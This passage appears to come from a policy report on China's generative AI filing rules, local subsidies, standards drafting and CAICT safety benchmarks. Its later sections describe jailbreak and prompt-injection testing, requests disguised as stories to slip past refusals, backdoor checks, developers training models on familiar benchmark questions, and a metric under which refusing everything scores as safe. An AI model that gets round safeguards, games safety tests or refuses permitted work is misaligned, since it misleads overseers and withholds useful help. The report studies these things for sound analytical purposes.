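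The bigger change is in how an assessor reaches a verdict. Under the 2024 document, a company could report that it only partly met the requirements, explain why and describe its plan to catch up. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal review all had to sign an in-house assessment. The 2025 standard has neither a signature rule nor a "partly met" result, and describes clause by clause what an assessor should inspect. To check where training data came from, for example, the assessor draws 1,000 items that the company collected itself and looks for a record of each one's source. The assessor also interviews the staff who monitor the service. This gives outside assessors more to verify than a signed declaration did.

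Some of the 2025 changes give companies more discretion. Under the 2024 document, providers were to take measures such as suspending service against users who entered illegal or unhealthy requests three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set and announce their own limit. TC260 also added checks for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, and a section on models that run on phones and other devices. It dropped a clause on the security of chip supplies and an instruction to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replicating AI and help with biological weapons. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures on training data, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

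### Review by the provincial office and the CAC

The start-up hands its documents to the CAC's Beijing office and creates test accounts so that officials can question the chatbot before launch. According to Bit Wise, officials can send a model back for more fine-tuning several times. The lawyers agreed that content security came first but disagreed about who does the testing. Some thought that provincial offices ran their own tests, others thought that these offices passed the documents to the national CAC, and some had heard that the CAC hired outside agencies.

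The CAC does not publish its tests, and no company formally fails them. A company whose model does not satisfy officials adjusts it and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. A refusal would give a company a decision to argue against, but a request for more changes only delays the company further.

Specialists have disagreed about whether this arrangement amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese AI policy quoted by Bit Wise, wrote that many companies merely registered their assessments and did not need a licence. Sheehan argued that officials had turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' reports of test accounts and repeated revisions support Sheehan's view of the full filing, while Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration of applications.

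When the national CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. Provincial offices announce approvals as they happen, and the CAC publishes a national update roughly every two months. The start-up must then show its model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The pace rose sharply during the year.

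| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the early 2026 additions come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The June totals come from Sabio's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?* (2026), and the July–August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The remaining figures were calculated by addition and subtraction.

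A rise in approvals may reflect more applications rather than faster review. The CAC lists only successful filings, so outsiders cannot work out a rejection rate.

The list also records model families rather than versions. Qian points out that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, and that most updates don't appear in the records. Under the 2025 standard, a company must repeat its self-assessment after an important update. Officials also stay in contact with providers after launch, much as they do with social media platforms. Even so, the start-up probably needs their goodwill most before its first launch, when it has no product on the market.

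### How long review takes

A full filing usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk. If the application fails and the company has to start again, the process can take about a year. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thoroughly reviewing only high-risk models. In August of that year, the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the procedure and reduce companies' costs.

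Apple may have waited far longer than usual for its filing. UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了* reports that Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, completed its filing on 8 July 2026. Its filing number, as given in ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), contains the digits 20250616. These look like a date almost 13 months earlier and may be when Apple applied, but the CAC has not explained them. Huawei, Xiaomi, Samsung and three other phone makers appeared in the same batch of on-device services, so the CAC may have held back the whole category until it had decided how to review it. The delay would therefore not show that officials singled out an American company.

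### Beijing's one-to-one guidance

Officials can also help before the formal review starts. At a press conference on 28 February 2026, Beijing's authorities described a "one-on-one" guidance service for companies preparing a filing. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that the service cut the average filing time from four months to two and helped 54 models to file and 43 products to register. The city had 216 filed models by then, the most in the country.

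The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks Second Globally in 2025 Digital Economy Benchmark City Evaluation* (2026) confirms the date and subject of the press conference. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the city's statement of 8 January, put the number of models at over 200, which makes 216 seven weeks later plausible. The two-month average comes from the press report and may partly reflect which companies received help, because well-prepared applicants would have finished sooner anyway.

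Saving two months can matter more to a small company than a cash prize. If the homework start-up spends 500,000 yuan a month and cannot charge customers until it launches, the time saved is worth about 1 million yuan. The press report does not say how the city chooses whom to help, so it is unclear whether the guidance is reserved for companies with strong safety practices or open to every applicant. In either case, companies learn from it how to pass the existing review.

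### The market for filing consultants

Companies without an official to guide them can pay for help with filing. A ChinaTalk reporter posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned Qwen and contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for a full generative AI filing. One seller offered to write the documents in 15 working days, estimated that the CAC's review would take four months, and promised a full refund if the application failed. The customer would still be responsible for improving the model.

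Established security companies sell services beyond paperwork. RealAI offers adversarial testing and monitoring after launch, and publishes research on AI safety. BotSmart sells "ideological alignment" tests and uses its own model to evaluate other models' answers. For foreign companies, AppInChina publishes guides to filing and registration, including Sabio's.

ChinaTalk's reporter concluded that the cost of filing is negligible for a large developer but daunting for a student start-up, which must meet the same requirements as Alibaba. Local subsidies can cover part of the cost once a company completes the filing. A filing proves less when a consultant writes the self-assessment report, because the report's quality may reflect the consultant's experience more than the applicant's working habits. The stage where officials question the chatbot themselves is harder to outsource.

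### Launching without a filing

A company that skips the procedure mainly risks an order to correct the breach and the loss of its product. Mondaq describes an unnamed company that added a question-and-answer feature to its app by calling a filed model and assumed that the model maker's filing covered it. The local CAC office disagreed and told the company to complete the necessary procedure and correct the breach.

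In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against AI abuses. Its first phase targeted unfiled models, among other problems. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that Shanghai's regulator had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and tools for cloning people's faces or voices without permission. By June 2025 the platforms and AI services involved had taken more than 2,700 agents offline and acted against more than 1,400 accounts. That month officials also summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion chatbot, though over lewd content rather than filing.

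The CAC began a new campaign in April 2026 and made failure to file or register a priority of its first phase. In that phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That total includes products with other violations, so it is not a count of those that lacked a filing. Enforcement through platforms and app stores cuts developers off from their users at once, so it may worry small developers more than a formal penalty would.

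The 28 October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article that commits the state to supporting AI, attending to ethics, and monitoring and assessing risks. These aims are general, and the duty to file still comes from the Interim Measures.

### Whether a safety record helps

A company gets no credit under either the 2025 standard or the 2024 document for a good safety record, a published safety framework or a signature on the AIIA commitments. An assessor following the 2025 standard would check the homework start-up's keywords, questions, data and procedures in the same way whether or not the company had signed the commitments.

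The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, four months before the AIIA published its safety commitments, so signing them cannot explain those approvals. The CAC does not publish when each company applied or how many revisions officials requested. Researchers would need both to tell whether signers have since moved through the process faster.

Signers might still have an easier time because the safety team they promised to set up could build the question banks and respond quickly when officials ask for changes. However, a company can set up such a team without signing.

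Officials could also favour signers in ways that leave no public trace, such as an earlier meeting or one fewer round of revision. Neither the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise nor the sellers who answered ChinaTalk described such treatment. The sellers claimed to know how to structure a submission and which faults lead officials to reject one, but none advised the supposed student start-up to sign a safety pledge.

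## Subsidies and market access that depend on the filing

Several Chinese cities pay developers for completing the generative AI filing, or refund part of the bill to customers who choose a filed model. Local industry departments run most of these schemes. The CAC decides which services go on its list, and the departments pay according to that list, so they don't have to examine the models themselves.

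### Payments to developers

Chongqing, a large city in south-west China, has the simplest scheme. Its economic and information technology commission and four other departments issued *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策* (2025), a support policy for software companies, on 25 December 2025. Under the policy, which runs until the end of 2027, a company receives 500,000 yuan when it obtains its first generative AI filing and nothing for a second.

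The other rewards in the policy suggest that Chongqing pays for filings because it sees them as another sign that a local company is growing. A company can get up to 500,000 yuan for a certificate showing that its software works with OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system that began at Huawei. It gets 200,000 yuan when its software revenue first passes 20 million yuan, and 20 million yuan when it first employs more than 10,000 software staff.

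In Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, a developer can receive up to 1 million yuan for its first generative AI filing and up to 200,000 yuan for the easier algorithm filing, according to rules reproduced by Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. A company that completes both receives only the larger sum.

The district also subsidises rent. To qualify, a developer normally needs annual revenue of 20 million yuan in its first year there, 50 million in its second and 100 million in its third. If a filed developer sets up a wholly owned subsidiary in the district, the subsidiary is exempt from those targets and can receive up to 60 percent of its rent, at most 800,000 yuan a year. Over three years the subsidy could reach 2.4 million yuan, more than twice the reward for the filing itself. It gives developers from elsewhere in China a reason to open an office in Haizhu.

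Zhuhai, another city in Guangdong province, proposed computing vouchers instead of a cash prize. Under its draft AI and robotics measures of March 2025, the vouchers would cover up to 50 percent of a company's computing costs, or up to 60 percent if the company had completed a filing. The draft names both the algorithm filing on deepfakes and the generative AI filing, but does not make clear whether a company needs one or both.

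The draft capped each company's vouchers at 10 million yuan a year, which limited the value of the extra 10 points. A company that spent 5 million yuan on computing would gain 500,000 yuan by filing. The gain would peak at about 1.7 million yuan, for a medium-sized company that spent 16.7 million. Companies that spent 20 million or more, including the largest developers, would reach the cap at the ordinary rate and receive no extra money for filing.

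### Refunds to customers who choose a filed model

Other cities subsidise the organisations that buy AI models. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area (E-Town), an industrial zone in the south-east of the capital, budgets 100 million yuan a year for "model vouchers". Its application guide, *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (北京经济技术开发区, 2026), offers organisations in the zone up to 50 percent of what they spent on AI models between August 2025 and June 2026, with a cap of 5 million yuan each per calendar year. The annual budget would cover only 20 organisations claiming the maximum.

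The customer must show that the CAC has filed the model, which it can do by looking it up on the regulator's website. It must also submit the contract, invoices and usage records, and it cannot have ownership ties to the seller. The refund covers cloud access and software that the customer runs on its own machines, but not hardware or labour.

The city of Beijing had already set the same condition for its 2024 model voucher, which was open to schools and hospitals as well as companies. The voucher refunded up to half the cost of using a model through an API, but only up to a fifth of the price of a model installed on the customer's own systems.

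Shenzhen vets the supplier as well as the model. Under operating rules that its industry bureau revised in 2026, a developer applies to join a list of approved suppliers, and it or an affiliate must have completed the filing. Customers who spend at least 500,000 yuan can then recover up to 30 percent of their spending, normally no more than 1 million yuan and never more than 2 million. The previous rules required them to spend at least 1 million, so the scheme is now more useful to smaller businesses.

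Xiamen's AI measures of April 2025 also refund up to 30 percent of the price of a filed model, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. The city's computing vouchers do not depend on filing, and organisations with less revenue get a higher rate.

The table shows what a customer would pay under each scheme for a 10 million yuan contract, assuming the whole contract qualifies and the city pays the highest rate.

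| Scheme | Cost with a filed model | Cost with an unfiled model | Advantage of the filed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing E-Town, 2026 | 5 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Beijing, 2024, API access | 5 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 5 million yuan |
| Beijing, 2024, own systems | 8 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Shenzhen, 2026 | 8 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
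| Xiamen, 2025 | 8 million yuan | 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 5 million yuan | 5 million yuan | None |

The Shenzhen figure falls to 1 million yuan at the normal limit. The limits also mean the refund covers a smaller share of large contracts. E-Town would still pay 5 million yuan towards a 40 million yuan contract, an eighth of the price.

These schemes give developers a commercial reason to file even where the law may not require it. A bank that buys a model only for its own staff, for example, loses its refund if the model is unfiled. Companies that run public chatbots must file anyway, so the vouchers reward them for something they would have done regardless.

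### Shanghai's vouchers do not mention filing

Shanghai spends more on vouchers than E-Town but does not make them conditional on filing. *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), the city's measures to expand the use of AI, set aside 600 million yuan for computing vouchers, 300 million for model vouchers and 100 million for vouchers to buy training data. As in E-Town, the model vouchers cover up to half of a contract, with a cap of 5 million yuan.

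*上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2026) gives the detailed instructions for this year. Applicants for model vouchers sign a general promise to obey the laws on copyright, data security and personal information, and not to endanger national security, but they do not have to prove that the model has a filing. Applicants for data vouchers make similar promises and agree to follow an industry guideline on building datasets.

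Officials check the spending far more closely. A company that applies for a computing voucher on its own lists each training task with its start and end times to the second, and brings the original logs so that reviewers can compare selected entries. An accountant audits the invoices and bank payments. Shanghai can evidently verify technical work in detail, but it uses that ability to confirm that companies used the chips they rented.

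The voucher itself gives a Shanghai company no added reason to file. A company that offers a service to the public still has to file under national rules, and reviewers might reject an applicant whose model clearly lacked a required filing.

### One developer's costs and rewards

Suppose a company in Chongqing has built a model that drafts contracts for law firms and has never filed. The sellers who answered ChinaTalk quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for help with the paperwork, and Chongqing would pay the company 500,000 yuan after a successful filing. On these figures, the company would gain 420,000 to 485,000 yuan by filing.

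The quoted prices cover the documents but not the work on the model. At three minutes each, one person would need 250 hours, or about six weeks, to check the standard's minimum samples by hand (4,000 items of training data and 1,000 answers), not counting the time to correct faults. If the company needs two engineers for three months at 40,000 yuan a month each, it would spend another 240,000 yuan and keep between 180,000 and 245,000 yuan of the reward.

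Delay can cost more than either. Suppose the company cannot launch until the CAC accepts the filing, and loses 300,000 yuan in profit for each month it waits. A two-month review would cost it 600,000 yuan and a five-month review 1.5 million. After the reward, the company would be between 355,000 and 420,000 yuan worse off with the two-month review, and about 1.3 million worse off with the five-month one.

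A large customer can change the result. E-Town's guide requires the customer, but not the supplier, to operate in the zone, so the Chongqing company could sell there. A law firm with a 10 million yuan budget would pay 5 million for the filed model after the refund, and the developer would have to halve its price to match that with an unfiled model. If the company wins the contract because of the filing, a profit margin of just over 13 percent would cover the loss even after a five-month review.

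However, the developer cannot expect to raise its price by the full 5 million yuan, because the law firm could claim the same refund on many of the more than a thousand other services on the CAC's list. A filing lets the developer compete for subsidised customers, but it gives no advantage over the other companies on the list.

Filing a model also makes it easier to sell to businesses that build public apps, because they can usually register an app that uses a filed model instead of filing the app itself. This advantage doesn't depend on a city's budget, so it may outlast the vouchers.

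Companies cannot count on subsidies. ChinaTalk found that local schemes often require a minimum model size or a locally registered company, and that some cities choose the winners by competition. Its reporter concluded that relying on subsidies was a gamble for a small firm. In Chongqing, a company that qualifies for several similar rewards receives only the best one.

### Public buyers and investors

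The filing condition already affects public spending on AI, because Beijing's 2024 vouchers covered schools and hospitals, and E-Town's cover public institutions. A hospital in E-Town may buy an unfiled model for its own staff, but it has to pay the full price. If a public body required the filing in a tender, an unfiled supplier could not win even with the lowest bid.

Xuhui, a Shanghai district with many AI companies, issued a tender for help with filing, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务* (2025), with a budget of 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to coach local developers until September 2026. The contractor must hold at least 40 sessions on filing and 20 on registration, and run training on the rules for labelling AI-generated content. Bidders earn points for staff who have coached companies through a filing before. The district says it wants every company that should file to do so.

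This help may be worth more to a small developer than it costs the district, because it arrives before the company files. Chongqing's reward comes after the company has paid its engineers and waited for the review.

Filing matters to investors too. MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in early January 2026, according to a stockbroker's weekly review, *CES 2026 举办，MiniMax、智谱港股上市* (金, 赵 and colleagues, 2026). Both developers have public services in mainland China, so their shareholders have an interest in the companies staying on good terms with the CAC. A 500,000 yuan reward would hardly affect a listed company's accounts, but an order to withdraw a popular chatbot could affect them noticeably.

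Vouchers can help AI companies by making their models cheaper for business customers. Shanghai's sample audit form lists models from MiniMax and SenseTime as example purchases. Buyers in Shanghai can get a refund on these models without proof of filing.

### What officials check before they pay

The E-Town voucher fits the definition of a conditional benefit well because customers value it and lose it if they choose an unfiled model, and an official can check the CAC's list in minutes. Chongqing's reward is equally easy to check. Both schemes can therefore encourage companies to file, but neither pays more for safety work that exceeds the filing's requirements.

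A developer that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons gets the same 500,000 yuan as one that doesn't, and its customers get the same refunds. Since the CAC lists model families rather than versions, a customer could also cite the original entry when claiming a refund for a much more capable update.

E-Town does judge quality when it awards 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million yuan directly to developers of specialised models. 北京经济技术开发区's *2026年人工智能行业大模型应用落地支持办事指南* (2026) bases scores on how advanced the product is, its market influence, its results and its prospects. Safety is not a listed criterion, although a company with a serious administrative penalty in the past three years cannot apply.

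Shenzhen's rules require applicants whose projects raise ethical or technological safety concerns to follow national rules and submit the required documents. This could stop a company from collecting a subsidy while ignoring an ethics review, but the requirement provides no money for precautions beyond the legal minimum. Haizhu's ordinary rent subsidy excludes companies that have had a "major safety accident", which in Chinese business rules usually refers to fires, injuries and similar events.

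Xuhui comes closer to paying for safety work. The district pays a contractor, which must run at least 15 safety tests on local companies' algorithms and suggest corrections. The tests are free to the developers and, much like the filing, check for the risk that a model will spread illegal content.

The clearest exception is in Shanghai's 2025 measures, under which the city offers to pay up to half the cost of building platforms that serve the AI industry, capped at 20 million yuan each. The supported purposes include testing and safety governance in frontier areas of AI. A laboratory could use the money to build a facility that tests many companies' models for dangerous abilities. A developer that only tested its own model would probably not qualify, because the subsidy is for shared services.

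## Drafting standards and taking official safety tests

City governments that pay for filing rely on a safety standard they did not write. Companies can help write such standards. They can also enter their models in official safety tests and show customers the results. The law does not require developers to do either before launching a product.

### From proposal to use

A ministry or a technical committee such as TC260 proposes a national standard, and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which runs the national system, decides whether to approve the project. The committee then picks a lead drafter, usually a state institute, which brings other organisations into a drafting group. After a public consultation, the group revises its text and the committee reviews it. The SAC then issues the final version jointly with its parent agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation.

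Standards numbered GB are legally mandatory. Those numbered GB/T are recommended, so a company may ignore one unless a contract, a regulation or an official's decision depends on it. The standard that CAC officials use for generative AI filing is a GB/T standard, but a developer that ignored it would struggle to get a public chatbot approved. In July 2026 the SAC approved work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to the weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026).

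The filing standard took about two years to get from its first draft to its entry into force.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | TC260 releases a first draft as a technical document |
| February 2024 | TC260 finalises the technical document |
| 28 April 2024 | TC260 invites companies to try out the draft national standard |
| 23 May 2024 | TC260 opens the draft national standard for comment |
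| 25 April 2025 | The SAC and its parent agency issue the standard |
| 1 November 2025 | The standard takes effect |

The last two dates come from the official text of GB/T 45654-2025. SESEC reports that at the April 2024 session, TC260's secretariat encouraged companies to join pilot trials of three draft standards on generative AI. A company that took part could find out which requirements its product failed and object while the committee could still change them.

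### Who sits in a drafting group

Some groups advertise for members, as in July 2024, when CAICT invited organisations to help draft a guide to compliance management for large models. Companies can also join through an association. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study comparing Chinese institutions with the British and American AI safety institutes, describes a working group on safety evaluation under the Cybersecurity Association of China, which the CAC manages. The Shanghai AI Laboratory leads the group, whose 16 members include Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and four other technology or telecoms companies. The laboratory has contributed to several safety standards through this group.

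TC260's draft practice guide on the secure use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), has an unusually full list of drafters. It names 22 organisations and 51 people, and ends with "and others". Practice guides, which TC260's secretariat publishes to help organisations apply laws and standards, carry less authority than national standards.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
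| State institutes, centres and laboratories | 14 | China Electronics Standardization Institute, CNCERT, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| State-owned banks | 2 | Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China |
| Technology companies | 6 | Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant Group |

The China Electronics Standardization Institute is listed first, as the lead drafter normally is in Chinese standards, and the six technology companies are listed last. Four of the six, or their parent groups, signed the AIIA commitments in 2024. Kuaishou and Xiaomi were not among the first signers, so a company evidently did not need to sign to take part in drafting. None of the younger model developers, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu or MiniMax, is on the list. Drafting takes staff time over many months, which start-ups can less easily spare.

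A company's influence also depends on the size of the drafting group. SenseTime's Shanghai subsidiary was the only company among the four drafters of a guide to testing models that handle both text and images. The others were the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a city certification centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. SenseTime probably had more say over that guide than Xiaomi had as one of 22 drafters.

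### What companies gain from drafting

Early notice gives drafters a limited advantage, since any company could read the draft filing standard from May 2024, more than 17 months before it took effect. Drafters also learn why a clause is there and which alternatives the group rejected, which helps them predict how officials will apply it.

A drafter can also argue about thresholds. Suppose a drafting group is choosing between pass marks of 90 and 95 percent, and one member's model gives acceptable answers 93 percent of the time. The higher mark would force that member to spend 3 million yuan on retraining. If the member's presence makes the lower mark 5 percentage points more likely, its seat is worth 150,000 yuan on this clause alone, enough to pay one engineer 40,000 yuan a month for almost four months.

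Being named on an official document may help a company's reputation, particularly if well-known institutions are named too. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that CAICT issued an open-model safety initiative with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency. Drafting also brings companies into contact with possible customers. The drafters of TC260's guide include two banks and data or research centres under the health, education, transport, emergency management and broadcasting authorities.

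Many local governments also pay cash awards to organisations that draft national standards. The sums vary by city and generally depend on whether the standard is published and where the company appears in the list of drafters, with the lead drafter typically receiving the most. A company would therefore receive the same money whether it had argued for a 90 percent pass mark or a 95 percent one.

### Whether drafters weaken the rules

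Companies that help write a standard have an interest in making it easy to meet, and the history of the filing standard gives this worry some support. The technical document included an instruction to pay attention to long-term dangers, but TC260 had removed it by the time it published the first draft of the national standard for public comment three months later.

TC260 also dropped the clause on chip supplies, which, according to CSET, was not in the October 2023 draft. Developers that depended on foreign chips would have welcomed its removal, but so would officials who wanted Chinese models to launch quickly. The published drafts do not show who asked for either deletion.

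Other changes, such as dropping the "partly met" result, went against companies' interests, and the pass marks did not fall. CSET also found the final standard much more detailed than an earlier draft, including procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission.

State bodies can also resist pressure from companies when they hold most of the seats in a drafting group, as they did in the one behind TC260's guide. Large companies do not always want lenient rules, because a strict rule with a high fixed cost can protect them from smaller competitors. If a requirement costs every developer 1 million yuan a year, a company with 100 million users pays 0.01 yuan per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays 100 yuan per user.

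Officials also need companies' technical knowledge. Without it they may write requirements that no developer can meet, as the CAC did in its 2023 draft rule. *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* (郑, 张 and 张, 2025) describes China's work on generative AI standards as being at an early stage, with too few technical and service standards. Standards committees therefore have good reason to invite model developers.

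The evidence does not show that drafters lowered the thresholds on political content or data. For frontier risk, omissions from the standard matter more than low thresholds, because a company doesn't need to argue for a lenient test of biological misuse if the drafting group leaves the subject out.

### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has tested AI products since 2018. By March 2024 it had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. In April 2024 it released the first results of a separate AI Safety Benchmark.

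CAICT built the benchmark with an AIIA committee. Its 400,000 questions are in Chinese, some with images or video, and fall under three headings. Social ethics includes discrimination, mental health and "AI consciousness", which covers models that demand rights or express hostility to humans. Data security covers personal information and company secrets. "Bottom lines and red lines" covers politically sensitive and illegal content.

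In the first round, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models. Most of the models came from Chinese companies, including Alibaba, 360, Zhipu and SenseTime, but one was Meta's Llama 2. CAICT did not need Meta's cooperation because anyone can download and test an open model. It depends on companies to volunteer mainly to test models they keep on their own servers.

CAICT gave each model two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals as successes. If a model answers a questions well and refuses r out of n, then

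Responsibility = a / n

Safety = (a + r) / n

The difference between the two scores is the model's refusal rate. Three invented models, each facing 1,000 questions, illustrate why CAICT needs both.

| Model | Good answers | Refusals | Bad answers | Responsibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 600 | 350 | 50 | 60% | 95% |
| Helpful | 850 | 50 | 100 | 85% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

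A company could get a perfect Safety Score with a useless product. Which of the other two models is better depends on the customer. The maker of a children's app might prefer the cautious one, while a law firm might accept more bad answers to get fewer refusals.

In a later round at the end of 2024, CAICT tested how well 16 models resisted attacks such as instructions hidden in a prompt. Its update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Jeff Ding concluded in *Abandoned?*, from his ChinAI newsletter, that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. He later corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models that CAICT had published in July 2025.

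Those tests covered 15 open models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that, in the tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. It also reports that the models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests when testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards.

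CAICT invited companies to register for its first round of safety tests in 2026, planned for June and July. It offered certificates and promised to publicise the results. According to ChinAI, the tests extend to smartphones with AI features, development platforms and security agents. They also include a test of how independently AI can write code, which seems to measure ability more than safety.

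### Why companies take part

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that several experts saw commercial incentives as an important reason for companies to take part in CAICT's evaluations, because companies could use their scores to show potential customers the quality of their products. Companies advertise such results. For example, the headline of a March 2024 article about a Baidu knowledge-management product said it had passed a CAICT assessment at the "highest level". That assessment was not a safety test, but a company could use a safety certificate in the same way.

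CAICT publishes most safety results without naming the models or companies, so a company can show a good score's certificate to a hospital or bank and keep quiet about a poor one. Without a list of participants, customers cannot tell whether a company that shows no certificate did badly or never entered.

Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to submit closed models, and CAICT learns about weaknesses it would otherwise miss. But it removes most of the penalty for a bad result. A developer whose model receives a high-risk rating may lose a marketing opportunity but does not have to explain the rating to its existing customers.

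Some companies also test models with CAICT. Ant Group and CAICT jointly examined DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found sensitive content in 6 percent of its reasoning processes, which a test of final answers alone could miss. Ant gained experience with official testing methods while studying a rival's model.

### The benchmark that MIIT opened to companies in July 2026

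MIIT's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, one of the drafters of TC260's guide, began work on a second benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the centre published a notice on Monday 13 July to recruit companies and experts to help build the benchmark, with applications due on Tuesday. If that meant the next day, companies that already knew about the plan had a large advantage.

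The centre argued that existing frameworks were inadequate for safety governance and that industry needed a standardised compliance platform. It planned to assess models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It would use human checks and automated methods, such as feeding a model large numbers of unusual inputs, to look for hallucinations, data leaks and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

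The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, as does the filing standard, so the centre has probably adopted the standard's list. If so, a company that helps build the benchmark will get practice for its filing, but not for tests of severe misuse or loss of control.

The centre does not appear to have published results or named the participating companies since July. *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026), an announcement from Shanghai's industry commission, describes a separate public testing platform launched in the city on 14 September, mainly for small and medium-sized companies. The certification centre that helped to draft the guide with SenseTime operates it. The platform tests models for illegal content, bias and factual errors, suggests improvements, checks labels on AI-generated content and looks for security flaws in code.

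The operator promises at least 95 percent accuracy in judging whether a model's answers break the rules, but at 95 percent a model could still fail a test it should pass. Suppose 8 percent of a model's answers are unacceptable, and the platform misjudges 5 percent of good and bad answers alike. It would correctly flag 7.6 percent of all answers and wrongly flag another 4.6 percent, or 12.2 percent in total. The model would then miss a 90 percent pass mark that it should have met. A small company could use the platform to find faults cheaply, but it would still need people to check the platform's judgments.

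### Practising for known questions

A published score rewards a company for doing well on the test, which may not be the same as making its model safer. High scores are more likely to mislead when companies help write the questions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues) presents short factual questions on safety topics such as law, policy and ethics. Its writers came from CAICT and from Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall business, and Alibaba also develops the Qwen models.

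Suppose a "low risk" certificate would add 10 million yuan to a developer's profit, and the developer has a 30 percent chance of getting one without further work. It could spend 4 million yuan making the model safer or 500,000 yuan training it to handle familiar types of question.

| Strategy | Chance on familiar questions | Expected gain after costs | Chance on new questions | Expected gain after costs |
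|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model safer | 80% | 1 million yuan | 80% | 1 million yuan |
| Practise familiar questions | 80% | 4.5 million yuan | 40% | 500,000 yuan |

Unless CAICT changes its question types enough, the developer gains more from practising them than from the safety work.

CAICT's benchmark has some protection against this. Its first round used less than 2 percent of the 400,000 questions in the bank, so a company could not easily memorise the answers. CAICT has also changed its methods of attack. It found that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at a rate 200 percent higher under such attacks. The published results also do not suggest that companies have learned to pass easily. All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination test had error rates above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

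Those poor results are weaker evidence than they seem, because CAICT can test open models whose developers never prepared for the benchmark. A company that registers for a certificate can choose which model to enter and prepare it beforehand, so its result may look better than those of the models it leaves out.

Familiar questions can also make a model look safer than it is. *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (沈, 2026) describes a test of 38 Chinese and foreign models on dangerous scientific requests. Most refused plain requests, but many failed when testers disguised similar requests as part of a story or scenario. The organisers recommended continuous retesting because both the attacks and the models change quickly. Some Chinese benchmarks have not kept up. By mid-2025, SuperCLUE-Safety had not added new models for about a year and a half, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Flames leaderboard still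 displayed results from 2023.

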